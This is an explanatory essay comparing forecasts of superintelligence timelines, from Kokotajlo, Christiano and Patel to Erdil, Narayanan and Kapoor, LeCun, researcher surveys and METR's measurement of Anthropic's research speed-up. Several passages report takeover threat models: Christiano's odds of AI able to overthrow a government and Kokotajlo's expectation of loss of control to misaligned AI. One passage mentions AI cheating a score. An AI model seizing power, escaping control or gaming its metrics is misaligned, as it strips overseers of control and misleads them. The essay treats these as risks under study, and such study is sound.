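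The whole forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though its authors want one. They call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or pace frontier development if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, since they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. If governments or companies take that advice, a missed date would not show that the reasoning was wrong.

### One in three, or a little under even

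Paul Christiano reaches a similar view without a model. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and used to run the US government's AI Safety Institute. He had recently joined OpenAI's board when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in November 2026. Speaking as a private citizen, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That is close to the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range, which covers a slightly longer period.

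Christiano's reasoning condenses the chain of premises. He says AI development is becoming more automated, which brings "rapid increases in the quality and quantity of labor applied to AI R&D" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Quality matters as well as quantity, because hiring more people gives a company more labour of about the same quality, whereas improving a model improves every copy of it at once. Christiano also accepts the fifth premise, arguing that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could end up with abilities that leave people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

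The warning about takeover within six to twelve months follows from this. He puts that risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers go at full speed. This is lower than his one-in-three estimate for superintelligence because developers could build such a system without losing control of it, and because he thinks some slowing is likely. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, a company that stopped in the middle of an intelligence explosion could lose the technology to China.

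Christiano's one in three is a judgement, with no calculation behind it that others can check. But he puts most of the probability on nothing of the kind happening within a year, which is easy to miss in an interview titled "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government".

Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter covers AI week by week, is very alarmed about where AI is leading but slightly more doubtful than the AI Futures Project about how soon it will get there. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under". He thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance, but he also worries that some people have overreacted and now treat it as the default.

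He was less impressed by the METR report than most of the forecasters who changed their dates. He writes that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months, and that forecasters who needed METR to confirm it should have changed their dates earlier. This is a fair criticism of the forecasters, but it also means that the report gave him little new evidence and that his estimate rests on his earlier reading of what the companies say about themselves.

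Mowshowitz does not settle on a year, mainly because the data on how fast AI progress is accelerating are noisy. When growth feeds on itself, a small difference in acceleration makes a large difference in when superintelligence arrives. He argues that a plan should work whether or not superintelligence comes in 2027. But he will be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slows down and nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2028.

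## The case for six or seven years, or somewhat longer

Some people accept most of the San Francisco argument but expect superintelligence several years later than its proponents do. They think AI will take over much of research and eventually outdo people at nearly everything. They expect this to take longer because AI may have further to go as a researcher than its recent results suggest, or because fast research may not be enough to transform everything else.

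### What Schmidt was waiting for

At the Abundance Summit in March 2026, Diamandis suggested that superintelligence might be two years off, or five, but would come within the next decade. Schmidt did not dispute this and gave no year of his own. He had already said that researchers did not agree on a method for self-improvement and that it worked only in limited demonstrations. He also thought that people still had to define success for the machine.

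Schmidt's example, in The Singju Post's transcript, came from DeepMind. After its program beat its human opponent at the board game Go in 2016, the same team turned to protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape. He called this the perfect problem because it had a defined endpoint. For the many problems without one, somebody has to supply a "validation function", a way of scoring the results, because AI systems "don't have common sense yet".

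His point about demonstrations is now out of date, because AI companies clearly use AI in their own research. In February, the month before he spoke, Claude led under 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, by the company's own count. By August it led more than 26 percent. The OpenAI researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. Both figures appear in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). "Leads" is Anthropic's word, and OpenAI's figure measures how much its researchers use the agents, not how much they benefit from them.

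The companies put agents to work inside the ordinary research process before scientists had agreed on a method. Each improvement to training in that process helps to produce the next model. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, a pseudonymous essay on LessWrong (invertedpassion, 2026), calls this a crude form of recursive improvement that is already happening. If crude methods are enough, the lack of an agreed method matters less than it seemed to in March.

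Schmidt's point about defining success has held up better. As invertedpassion explains, AI companies buy thousands of simulated work environments for their models to practise in. For instance, someone who knows how to arrange a cross-border company buyout designs the documents, the task and the criteria for a good result. Supplying these environments is already a $10 billion industry. AI agents are taking over parts of the job, including interviewing the expert, but they still rely on the expert to know what a good buyout looks like. METR found that models could not design one useful test of AI, which suggests they have the same weakness in AI research.

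Schmidt may no longer hold his March view, if the November message that Mark shared is genuine.

### Erdil's economic argument

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to work at Epoch AI, has the most developed case for a later date. In his November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo, he said he disagreed with both Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about the software-only singularity. This is an intelligence explosion that needs no extra chips and little new real-world data, and lasts long enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months.

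Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. Patel's summary of the debate puts Erdil's estimate at 20 percent before 2029, which may slightly overstate his view because it applies the top of his range to a shorter period.

Erdil (2025) had set out his economic reasoning a year and a half earlier, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He asked which trend a forecaster should extrapolate. Nobody knows how impressive an AI system must be before it can do every remote job, though many people see how impressive AI has become and feel that little remains. Erdil preferred to extrapolate spending. He used the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, because it reflects what the whole industry spends on them.

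He then estimated how large that revenue would be once AI could do all the work that people can do from home. Wages make up about 60 percent of the American economy, and jobs that people can do remotely account for 46 percent of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

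If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion seven or eight years after April 2025, in 2032 or 2033, which is around six years from now. If it kept adding the same number of dollars each quarter, as it had since early 2023, getting there would take centuries. Erdil thought centuries was far too pessimistic, but that seven or eight years was too optimistic because very fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but its growth rate fell by a factor of ten after the dotcom boom.

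Erdil chose a middle path, in which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. The result depends heavily on that figure. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. With no slowdown, all seven doublings take seven years. If the growth rate falls by 10 percent at each doubling, they take about ten years, at 20 percent they take fifteen, and at Erdil's 30 percent they take 26. Erdil wrote that any allowance for a slowdown leads to a forecast of several decades, but a mild slowdown leads to about a decade.

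Erdil also compared the computing power of the world's AI chips with that of the world's human brains. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimated that they are only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that the tasks evolution has made easy for us are the hardest for machines. Erdil inferred that an AI able to do every remote job would at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaced.

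Erdil estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁵ for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹, roughly 2,500 times less. If chips kept getting cheaper at the usual rate and the world spent $10 trillion a year on them, AI would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains by 2045. He considered 2045 a reasonable default date for AI's work to become more important to the economy than people's.

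Both calculations estimate when an economy will be automated, but superintelligence could come much earlier. A company could have a system that outperforms every human expert but only enough chips to run a few thousand copies. At that point, Nvidia's revenue would not have reached $20 trillion, and most people would still have their jobs. The revenue trend would also give little warning of an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory, because customers pay for models only after companies release them. So Erdil's long forecast depends on his doubts about the software-only singularity, and the revenue trend cannot support those doubts.

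His main reason for doubt in 2025 was that researchers need chips and data as well as ideas. He wrote that many important advances work only at large scale, so finding them requires paying for large experiments. He also thought a researcher's job is messier than writing code and interpreting results, so automating it should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. He admitted these arguments were "not very strong".

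Erdil's forecasts have moved towards Kokotajlo's. In April 2025 he gave about a 10 percent chance, over a decade, that algorithms would improve ten times faster while the supply of computing power no more than doubled. He now gives something similar a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years. In his essay he put the automation of all remote work about 20 years away, and in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that same April, Patel asked him why it should take another 30. His median for full automation is now 2040, five to fifteen years sooner than those figures imply.

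### Kokotajlo's reply, and a test in 2027

Kokotajlo began by correcting Patel, who had introduced him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AI in a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. He considers it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. After that he expects progress to speed up a lot, though he is somewhat unsure how much.

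Kokotajlo then addressed the shortage of data. Today's models need far more examples than a person does to learn the same thing. Erdil treats this weakness as a permanent limit, but Kokotajlo thinks it and others like it will "melt away relatively quickly" once research accelerates, leaving systems that learn fast from all sorts of experience.

Kokotajlo's reply works well for data, because how much a model needs depends partly on its design, which better research can change. It is weaker on chips, because it assumes the acceleration that Erdil doubts. Someone still has to find the methods that let AI learn from less data, and if those methods can be judged only in large experiments, which need many chips, the search will be slow however many automated researchers take part.

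Full automation of AI research would therefore test their disagreement much better than the passing of 2027. If AI research is fully automated and progress speeds up only a little, Erdil is right about the bottlenecks. If it isn't automated by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo can fairly point out that he put nearly half the probability on later dates.

Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any game on Steam and fold laundry at about human speed, which is bold for someone whose median for full automation is 2040. But folding laundry is a long way from skilled manual work. Schmidt, who runs a rocket company, said in March that the people who assemble its rockets use judgement and precision that robots will not match "for a long time". If Erdil's full automation includes jobs like theirs, his 2040 date could fall long after the first superintelligence.

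The prediction about games could be informative, depending on how the AI learns to play. Success after the equivalent of a thousand years of practice at one game would show only that training works. An AI that picks up an unfamiliar game in an afternoon, as a teenager can, would have an ability that today's models mostly lack and that Patel long thought essential.

### Why Patel changed his mind

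Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. He had long complained that models could not learn on the job, which made them much less useful than their test scores suggested.

A newly hired video editor may be no better than an AI model on the first day. After six months, the editor knows which jokes the boss cuts, what the audience skips and how to avoid last month's mistakes. An AI model does not learn this way from use once its training is finished. It can keep notes or reread old conversations, but these are a poor substitute for six months' experience.

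Patel still believes this. In his November reply to critics, he says that AI is currently worse than people at almost everything and that it is "totally wrong" to think GPT-6 could already automate all office work. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, but cannot do his video editor's job.

He used to think AI had to be able to learn on the job before it could transform the economy. He now thinks AI can automate AI research without that ability, and that the automated researchers will then work out how to build systems that learn this way.

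AI's progress in mathematics did the most to persuade him. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without being able to do either.

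He thinks this kind of ability is worth even more in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, so a correct proof that teaches them nothing disappoints them, but AI companies mostly want better models and will use a trick that nobody can explain. He says recent AI progress has needed little new theory, and much of it came from combining ideas that others had already published. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

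This argument is persuasive up to a point, but trying an idea that fails takes far fewer resources in mathematics than in AI. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, while many AI ideas need a training run to test, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The transformer example also benefits from hindsight. Douglas knows which of the ideas available in 2015 turned out to matter, but a researcher at the time would have had to pick them out from hundreds of others.

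A reader named Cindy Wu raised a different objection. Before AI can improve a score, she argued, somebody has to define one that captures what people want and that the AI cannot cheat, and Patel had skipped this hard part. Her objection is close to Schmidt's point about the validation function. Patel answers that several good scores already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar game. He argues that techniques which raise such scores also tend to help elsewhere. For example, researchers built the transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images.

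Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without knowing any other field. But models also learn from the practice environments that invertedpassion describes, and those still draw on experts from outside AI. The finding covers only the first stage of training, so much of Wu's objection remains unanswered.

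Patel now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field to follow by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He imagines a single year with as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That speed-up would be three times the one METR estimated at Anthropic, so even if METR is right, most of what Patel expects has yet to happen.

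Someone who thinks learning on the job is part of being a good researcher can still hold Patel's old position. Good researchers remember which experiments misled them and gradually develop a feel for what will work. If AI research requires that kind of experience, AI will have to be able to learn on the job before it can automate the research that was expected to give it that ability.

### Whether people changed their minds too much

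Karthik Tadepalli initially accepted the November revisions and wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but within three weeks of METR's report he had grown uncomfortable with that position. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people revised their views too far, too quickly. He thinks Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them and that extra computing power for experiments explains more of the acceleration than METR allowed. He adds that evidence about AI research doesn't show how easily AI will master other fields.

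He also points to Google DeepMind's recovery. If stronger internal models were the main driver of progress, Anthropic and OpenAI should have widened their lead over rivals. He himself had mostly stopped expecting DeepMind to compete, but its Gemini 4 models then caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks. However, DeepMind's own results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic.

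DeepMind's return is better evidence against one company pulling far ahead than against acceleration. All three companies could be speeding up, with the one behind speeding up most, or DeepMind may have used its chips better than before. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind probably still trails on internal models. But a forecaster who thinks the best internal models now decide the race should have been surprised by its return.

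He calls people's revisions to their forecasts "suspiciously asymmetric" and notes that some posted about feeling physically ill when they saw METR's results. Fear is a poor guide to how much a forecast should change. A forecaster who moved a date two years earlier because of METR's report should have been ready to move it somewhat later when DeepMind caught up.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had offered an explanation for such reactions in September. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) says that the AI companies and the competitive San Francisco scene around them amplify any worry about AI. He writes that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were already very anxious a year earlier, and that seeing thousands of agents do useful work has made them more so. He remembers similar alarms in 2023 and 2024, when the main dangers did not arrive when expected. His account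 explains how people could become more frightened than the evidence warrants, but it can't show that they have, and he agrees that the agents are fairly productive.

Tadepalli concludes only that superintelligence is unlikely in 2027, and he gives no later date. Someone could agree with all his criticisms and still expect superintelligence in 2029, which is within San Francisco's three-year forecast.

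### How much the two camps share

Patel expected Erdil and Kokotajlo to debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Neither thinks the difference between their probabilities is huge, and both say if making superintelligence go well requires a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China.

They also agree that progress could eventually become explosive. Erdil expects AI to automate much of the economy first. The extra wealth would then pay for more chips, factories and research, which would speed up both AI and economic growth. This feedback loop would start later than Kokotajlo's because it needs power stations and construction crews as well as software. Schmidt told the Abundance Summit that he keeps asking his friends when the curve of AI progress will flatten. He is sure there is a limit, but "we have not found it yet".

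Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree more about what to do now. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to slow down substantially before they automate their own research. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

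## The case for decades, or for gradual change instead of an arrival

Erdil and Kokotajlo give very different dates, but both expect a time when AI does nearly all the work. Other people who follow AI closely expect it to change the economy over several decades, as electricity did, without reaching such a point. Some of them doubt that "superintelligence" describes anything a laboratory could build.

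### AI as normal technology

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that it will spread at about the pace of earlier tools. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. They reject the view of AI as "a separate species" and expect its economic effects to take decades.

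Their forecast depends on a distinction between methods, applications and adoption. A method is a technique, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. An application is a product that someone builds with it. Adoption happens when people and organisations use the product and change how they work to suit it. In his slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The language model is the method and an AI code editor is the application. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. Much later, society adapts, and software might become extremely personalised.

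Methods improve only as fast as developers can find out what works. A chess program can play itself millions of times overnight, but a self-driving car has to learn on roads, where its mistakes can kill people. Many jobs also depend on unwritten knowledge that an AI can learn only by doing the job.

Applications take time because a capable model can still be an unreliable product. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

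Adoption is usually the slowest of all. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they had redesigned their factories around electric power and reorganised the work, which took about forty years. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that the speed of adoption "depends on the rate at which human behavior can change". He added that people focus too much on AI companies and too little on the other companies that will have to use AI.

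This argument and the short forecasts address different situations. The three-year case is almost entirely about AI companies, where the limits on applications and adoption are weakest. An AI company builds the model and the tools and is the first to use them. It can let an agent run an experiment without a hospital's approval, and it can reorganise its staff in weeks. This helps explain how Claude could take on so much of Anthropic's research within a few months.

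So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about every hospital and factory, an intelligence explosion could still happen inside a laboratory. Only their point about methods applies there. If AI researchers can learn what works only from large, slow experiments, automating the researchers will help less than Kokotajlo expects. This is close to Erdil's argument about bottlenecks and is open to the same replies.

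Outside the laboratories, the evidence of 2026 fits the essay fairly well. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a May 2026 reply that finds significant flaws in the essay, concedes that the labour market is changing slowly. Someone who expects superintelligence soon can answer that today's AI spreads slowly because it does only parts of jobs, so companies have to rearrange everything else around it. An AI that could do a whole job would fit into the company as it is, as a new employee does. That would remove many of the delays, but not those caused by laws, liability and customers' distrust, which greater intelligence does least to reduce.

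### Whether "superintelligence" means anything

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the concept of superintelligence. They think it treats intelligence as a single scale, with mice low, people higher and future machines far above people. They prefer to ask about power, the ability to change the world. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago but vastly more power, because of better tools and more knowledge. On this view, AI is another such tool, and even a very capable AI has only as much power as people give it.

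"AI as Normal Technology" argues that there are relatively few real tasks where human limits are so severe that machines can leave people far behind, as they have in chess. Evidence can test this claim. For example, the paper expects no such gap in forecasting political events or in persuading people to act against their own interests.

Mathematics now looks more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor might have expected. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. Narayanan could say that this was a person using a very good tool, and that mathematics resembles chess because a computer can check the answer. Kapoor would probably say something similar, since he was not surprised by METR's November results, which showed AI improving most on work that a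 computer can score. But if software, security research and mathematics are all exceptions, it begins to look doubtful that the exceptions are "relatively few".

The objection that intelligence has no single scale barely weakens the definitions that forecasters use. Top-expert-dominating AI, for example, has to beat human experts in a long list of comparisons, and a system could do that whether or not intelligence is one quantity. The distinction between capability and power is more useful, because it separates the date when such a system arrives from the date when it changes the world.

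Michael I. Jordan is a pioneer of machine learning now at the French research institute Inria. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with the newspaper Libération, he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term", though he says it is not absurd. He blames its popularity on young employees who have never built products for real customers. That may be true of some employees, but it does not describe the people who made the forecasts in November, several of whom have worked on AI for a decade or more.

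Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in that phrase refers to. At present, it is a company, with its staff, chips, customers and investors, and the model is one part of it. Even if a model writes its successor's code, the company still has to buy the chips to train that successor. The phrase makes the process sound more self-contained than it is, although the process could still be fast.

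### What Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded

Narayanan and Kapoor have largely kept their position. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) restates their thesis and explains why they see no easy middle ground between it and *AI 2027*. They also renamed their newsletter after the original essay and planned to finish a book on the thesis in late 2026.

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their guide, the release of GPT-5 had just disappointed many people, and some of them had moved towards the "normal technology" view as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor did not welcome this. They questioned how reliable anyone's evidence can be if one update to one product changes their view of where AI is going. This is admirably consistent, and it also means that one impressive model is unlikely to change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds. The worry is that a long series of impressive models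 may not change their minds either. Rapid adoption across ordinary businesses would be much better evidence against their thesis, and that has not happened yet.

The thesis allows for more capable AI than its name suggests. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan imagines chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. The post expresses doubt that a machine could do that without thinking roughly as flexibly as a person, and that "normal" is the right word for such a machine. If the description is accurate, Narayanan disagrees with the San Francisco consensus less about what AI will be able to do than about who will be in charge and how long the change will take.

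### Right about the direction

Narayanan is one of several guests whom the philosopher Dan Williams calls responsible sceptics. By this he means people who accept that AI is improving quickly, and who do not call models fancy autocomplete, predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something a machine could never copy. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, published two days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Williams (2026) says he broadly shares their scepticism but wants to point out its limits.

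Williams divides the short-forecast view into claims about self-improvement, superintelligence and the transformation of society. Each claim predicts the direction, speed and scale of a change, and he thinks the best sceptical arguments don't dispute the direction.

| Claim | Direction the sceptics accept | Speed and scale they doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI does more of the work of building AI | Most of that work within a few years, with dramatically faster progress |
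| Superintelligence | AI surpasses people at more and more tasks | Systems far beyond the best people at virtually every task, soon afterwards |
| Transformation | AI changes society a great deal | Perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade |

The sceptics expect self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and social change to be more gradual. An uneven superintelligence might prove theorems nobody else can and still be a poor manager. Whether that counts as superintelligence depends on how strictly one reads "virtually all" in the definition.

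One of Williams's general reasons for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare. The short forecasts predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years, so Williams considers them unlikely before looking at the evidence.

How strongly this argument supports the sceptic depends on the starting probability. Suppose someone begins with a 1 in 100 chance that the short forecast is right, then sees evidence that is 20 times likelier if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. The probability rises to about 17 percent. Starting from 1 in 1,000, the same evidence raises it to only about 2 percent. Two careful people can therefore agree about everything that happened in 2026 and still disagree widely about how likely the forecast is. History does not settle which starting probability to use, because transformations on this scale are almost unknown, but so are technologies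 that can do research.

Williams acknowledges that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that the people who make short forecasts have a better record of predicting AI's abilities than many of their critics. He concludes that sceptics must allow that the short forecasts may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in society's collective decisions.

Williams is persuasive about the decisions, but a forecast can be "directionally correct" and still get the timing wrong. I. J. Good was directionally correct in 1965, yet he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. A government deciding whether to prepare for 2028 or 2050 needs to know the timing, which is the part of the forecast that Williams doubts.

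He also does not dismiss the short forecasts as fraud, though he says it would be nice to. AI works, unlike the blood-testing technology that Elizabeth Holmes's company sold, and many people outside the AI companies share the forecasts.

Salvaggio is more suspicious of the companies' commercial motives. He points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's November report and planned to sell its shares to the public about two weeks later at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. But LeCun, one of the field's best-known sceptics, calls the companies' warnings that AI could kill everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" in Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Commercial motives are a good reason to discount what Anthropic reports about its own productivity, but not to discount a proof that a computer has checked.

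### What AI researchers said when someone asked them

People who expect decades often cite Katja Grace and her colleagues' autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was when high-level machine intelligence would exist, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. The median answer was 2047.

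Another question was when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2116.

These medians are 69 years apart, although the two events are nearly the same. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, that full automation requires companies to deploy the technology as well as invent it, which may explain the gap. The survey told respondents to ignore adoption and consider only what would be feasible, but some may have thought about adoption anyway.

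The order of the questions may matter more. Respondents were asked about particular occupations, such as surgeon and lorry driver, before they were asked about all labour. It is harder to say when a machine will replace the last surgeon than to say that it will eventually do "every task". Grace and her colleagues did not know how much of the gap such differences explained. Whatever the cause, the answers are not settled beliefs about a date. Sarma and colleagues report that changes in wording can move the median by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

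The answers also date from 2023, when models still struggled with arithmetic, although the results appeared in a journal in October 2025. Since the previous survey in 2022, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation had moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The survey is now better evidence of how quickly researchers were changing their minds than of when either milestone will be reached. Even in 2023, respondents gave machines a 10 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027.

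More recent forecasts give earlier dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, by early 2026 the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power fell in the 2030s. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel of experts in 2025 about several scenarios for 2030. On average they gave about a one in four chance to the fastest, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. They took that scenario seriously, but thought it much less likely than the San Francisco consensus implies. They answered before the mathematical results of 2026 and METR's report on Anthropic.

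Sarma and colleagues, who had language models write most of their first draft, do not endorse a date. They say people should reconsider longer forecasts if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Neither signal had clearly appeared by November. The best models' task horizon was about one working week, and Claude was leading only about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August. At the recent pace, models would reach two-week tasks in the spring of 2027. Real projects are messier than METR's tasks, so the signal would probably come later, but it could come well before a new survey of thousands of researchers.

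### Doubts about language models

Some researchers expect a long wait because they think today's approach cannot lead to superintelligence. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76 percent of the respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI.

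The computer scientist Cal Newport made the same argument in September 2026, after Anthropic employees said publicly that AI might kill billions of people within a few years. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. He thinks larger language models will not be enough, because many other innovations are missing.

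Most of this is compatible with a short forecast. If automated researchers can supply whatever today's models lack, as Patel expects, a missing innovation delays superintelligence only until they find it. For the argument to support a forecast of decades, a sceptic has to show that language models cannot make such discoveries, and the 2025 survey did not include that question.

Yann LeCun has the most detailed account of what is missing. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers language models a dead end. He wants to replace them with world models, which learn how the physical world behaves and predict the effects of their own actions.

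LeCun made the case again in Seoul in October, in remarks reported in 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese write-up of a Korea Herald story. A language model produces text by predicting the next word. LeCun says this works very well for programming and mathematics, which consist of fairly predictable sequences, but most information about the real world is much harder to predict. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, he says, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, or a robot that can do a new task without training.

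LeCun's comparison slightly overstates how quickly a teenager learns to drive, because the teenager has spent more than fifteen years learning how objects move before the first lesson. But a driving company's cars have had far more time on the road than any learner, so the gap he describes is real. LeCun has a commercial interest in world models, just as Anthropic has one in language models.

LeCun concedes that language models can be good at programming and mathematics, which are a large part of AI research. If they excel at both, they might automate much of the work of inventing world models, and the approach he calls a dead end could speed up his own. He could reply that a world model has to learn from cameras and robots, and that physical experience accumulates slowly no matter how many researchers there are. Good simulators would ease that problem, but a simulator accurate enough to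 teach a robot about the world already contains much of the knowledge the robot needs.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, told the GITEX technology summit in Dubai in December that there will be no AGI in 2027, because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. He also said that about 90 percent of companies investing in AI get no return. If that is roughly right, it supports Narayanan's point about the gap between a capable model and a useful product.

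AI's results in mathematics this year show how much it can achieve without being reliable when its failed attempts can be discarded. A model that fails at a proof 99 times and succeeds once has still proved the theorem, because a computer can check each attempt and reject the failures. Nobody can discard a failed surgery or company merger in the same way. AI research is somewhere in between, since a small experiment is enough to expose some bad ideas, but others become apparent only in a large training run.

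## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to finish and interpret the results, so a company could automate most of its coding and still improve its models only about as fast as before. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the most direct public attempt to measure the pace of improvement, and the short forecasts rely heavily on it.

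### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR called this "unprecedented access" in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

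The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benjamin Todd, who later extended Anthropic's automation trend, compared the two versions in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*. He guessed that AECI gives more weight to coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's version depends more on mathematics at the top end. He thought AECI was the one to watch because coding skill matters more for starting a feedback loop.

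METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic therefore made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it assumes that the method of analysis is right. Other reasonable methods gave METR estimates from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9.

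When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the surge is only a correction. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would inflate their scores and hide some of the real acceleration. The lower figure is the better starting point for estimating how fast the whole industry is moving, but an intelligence explosion would need only one company.

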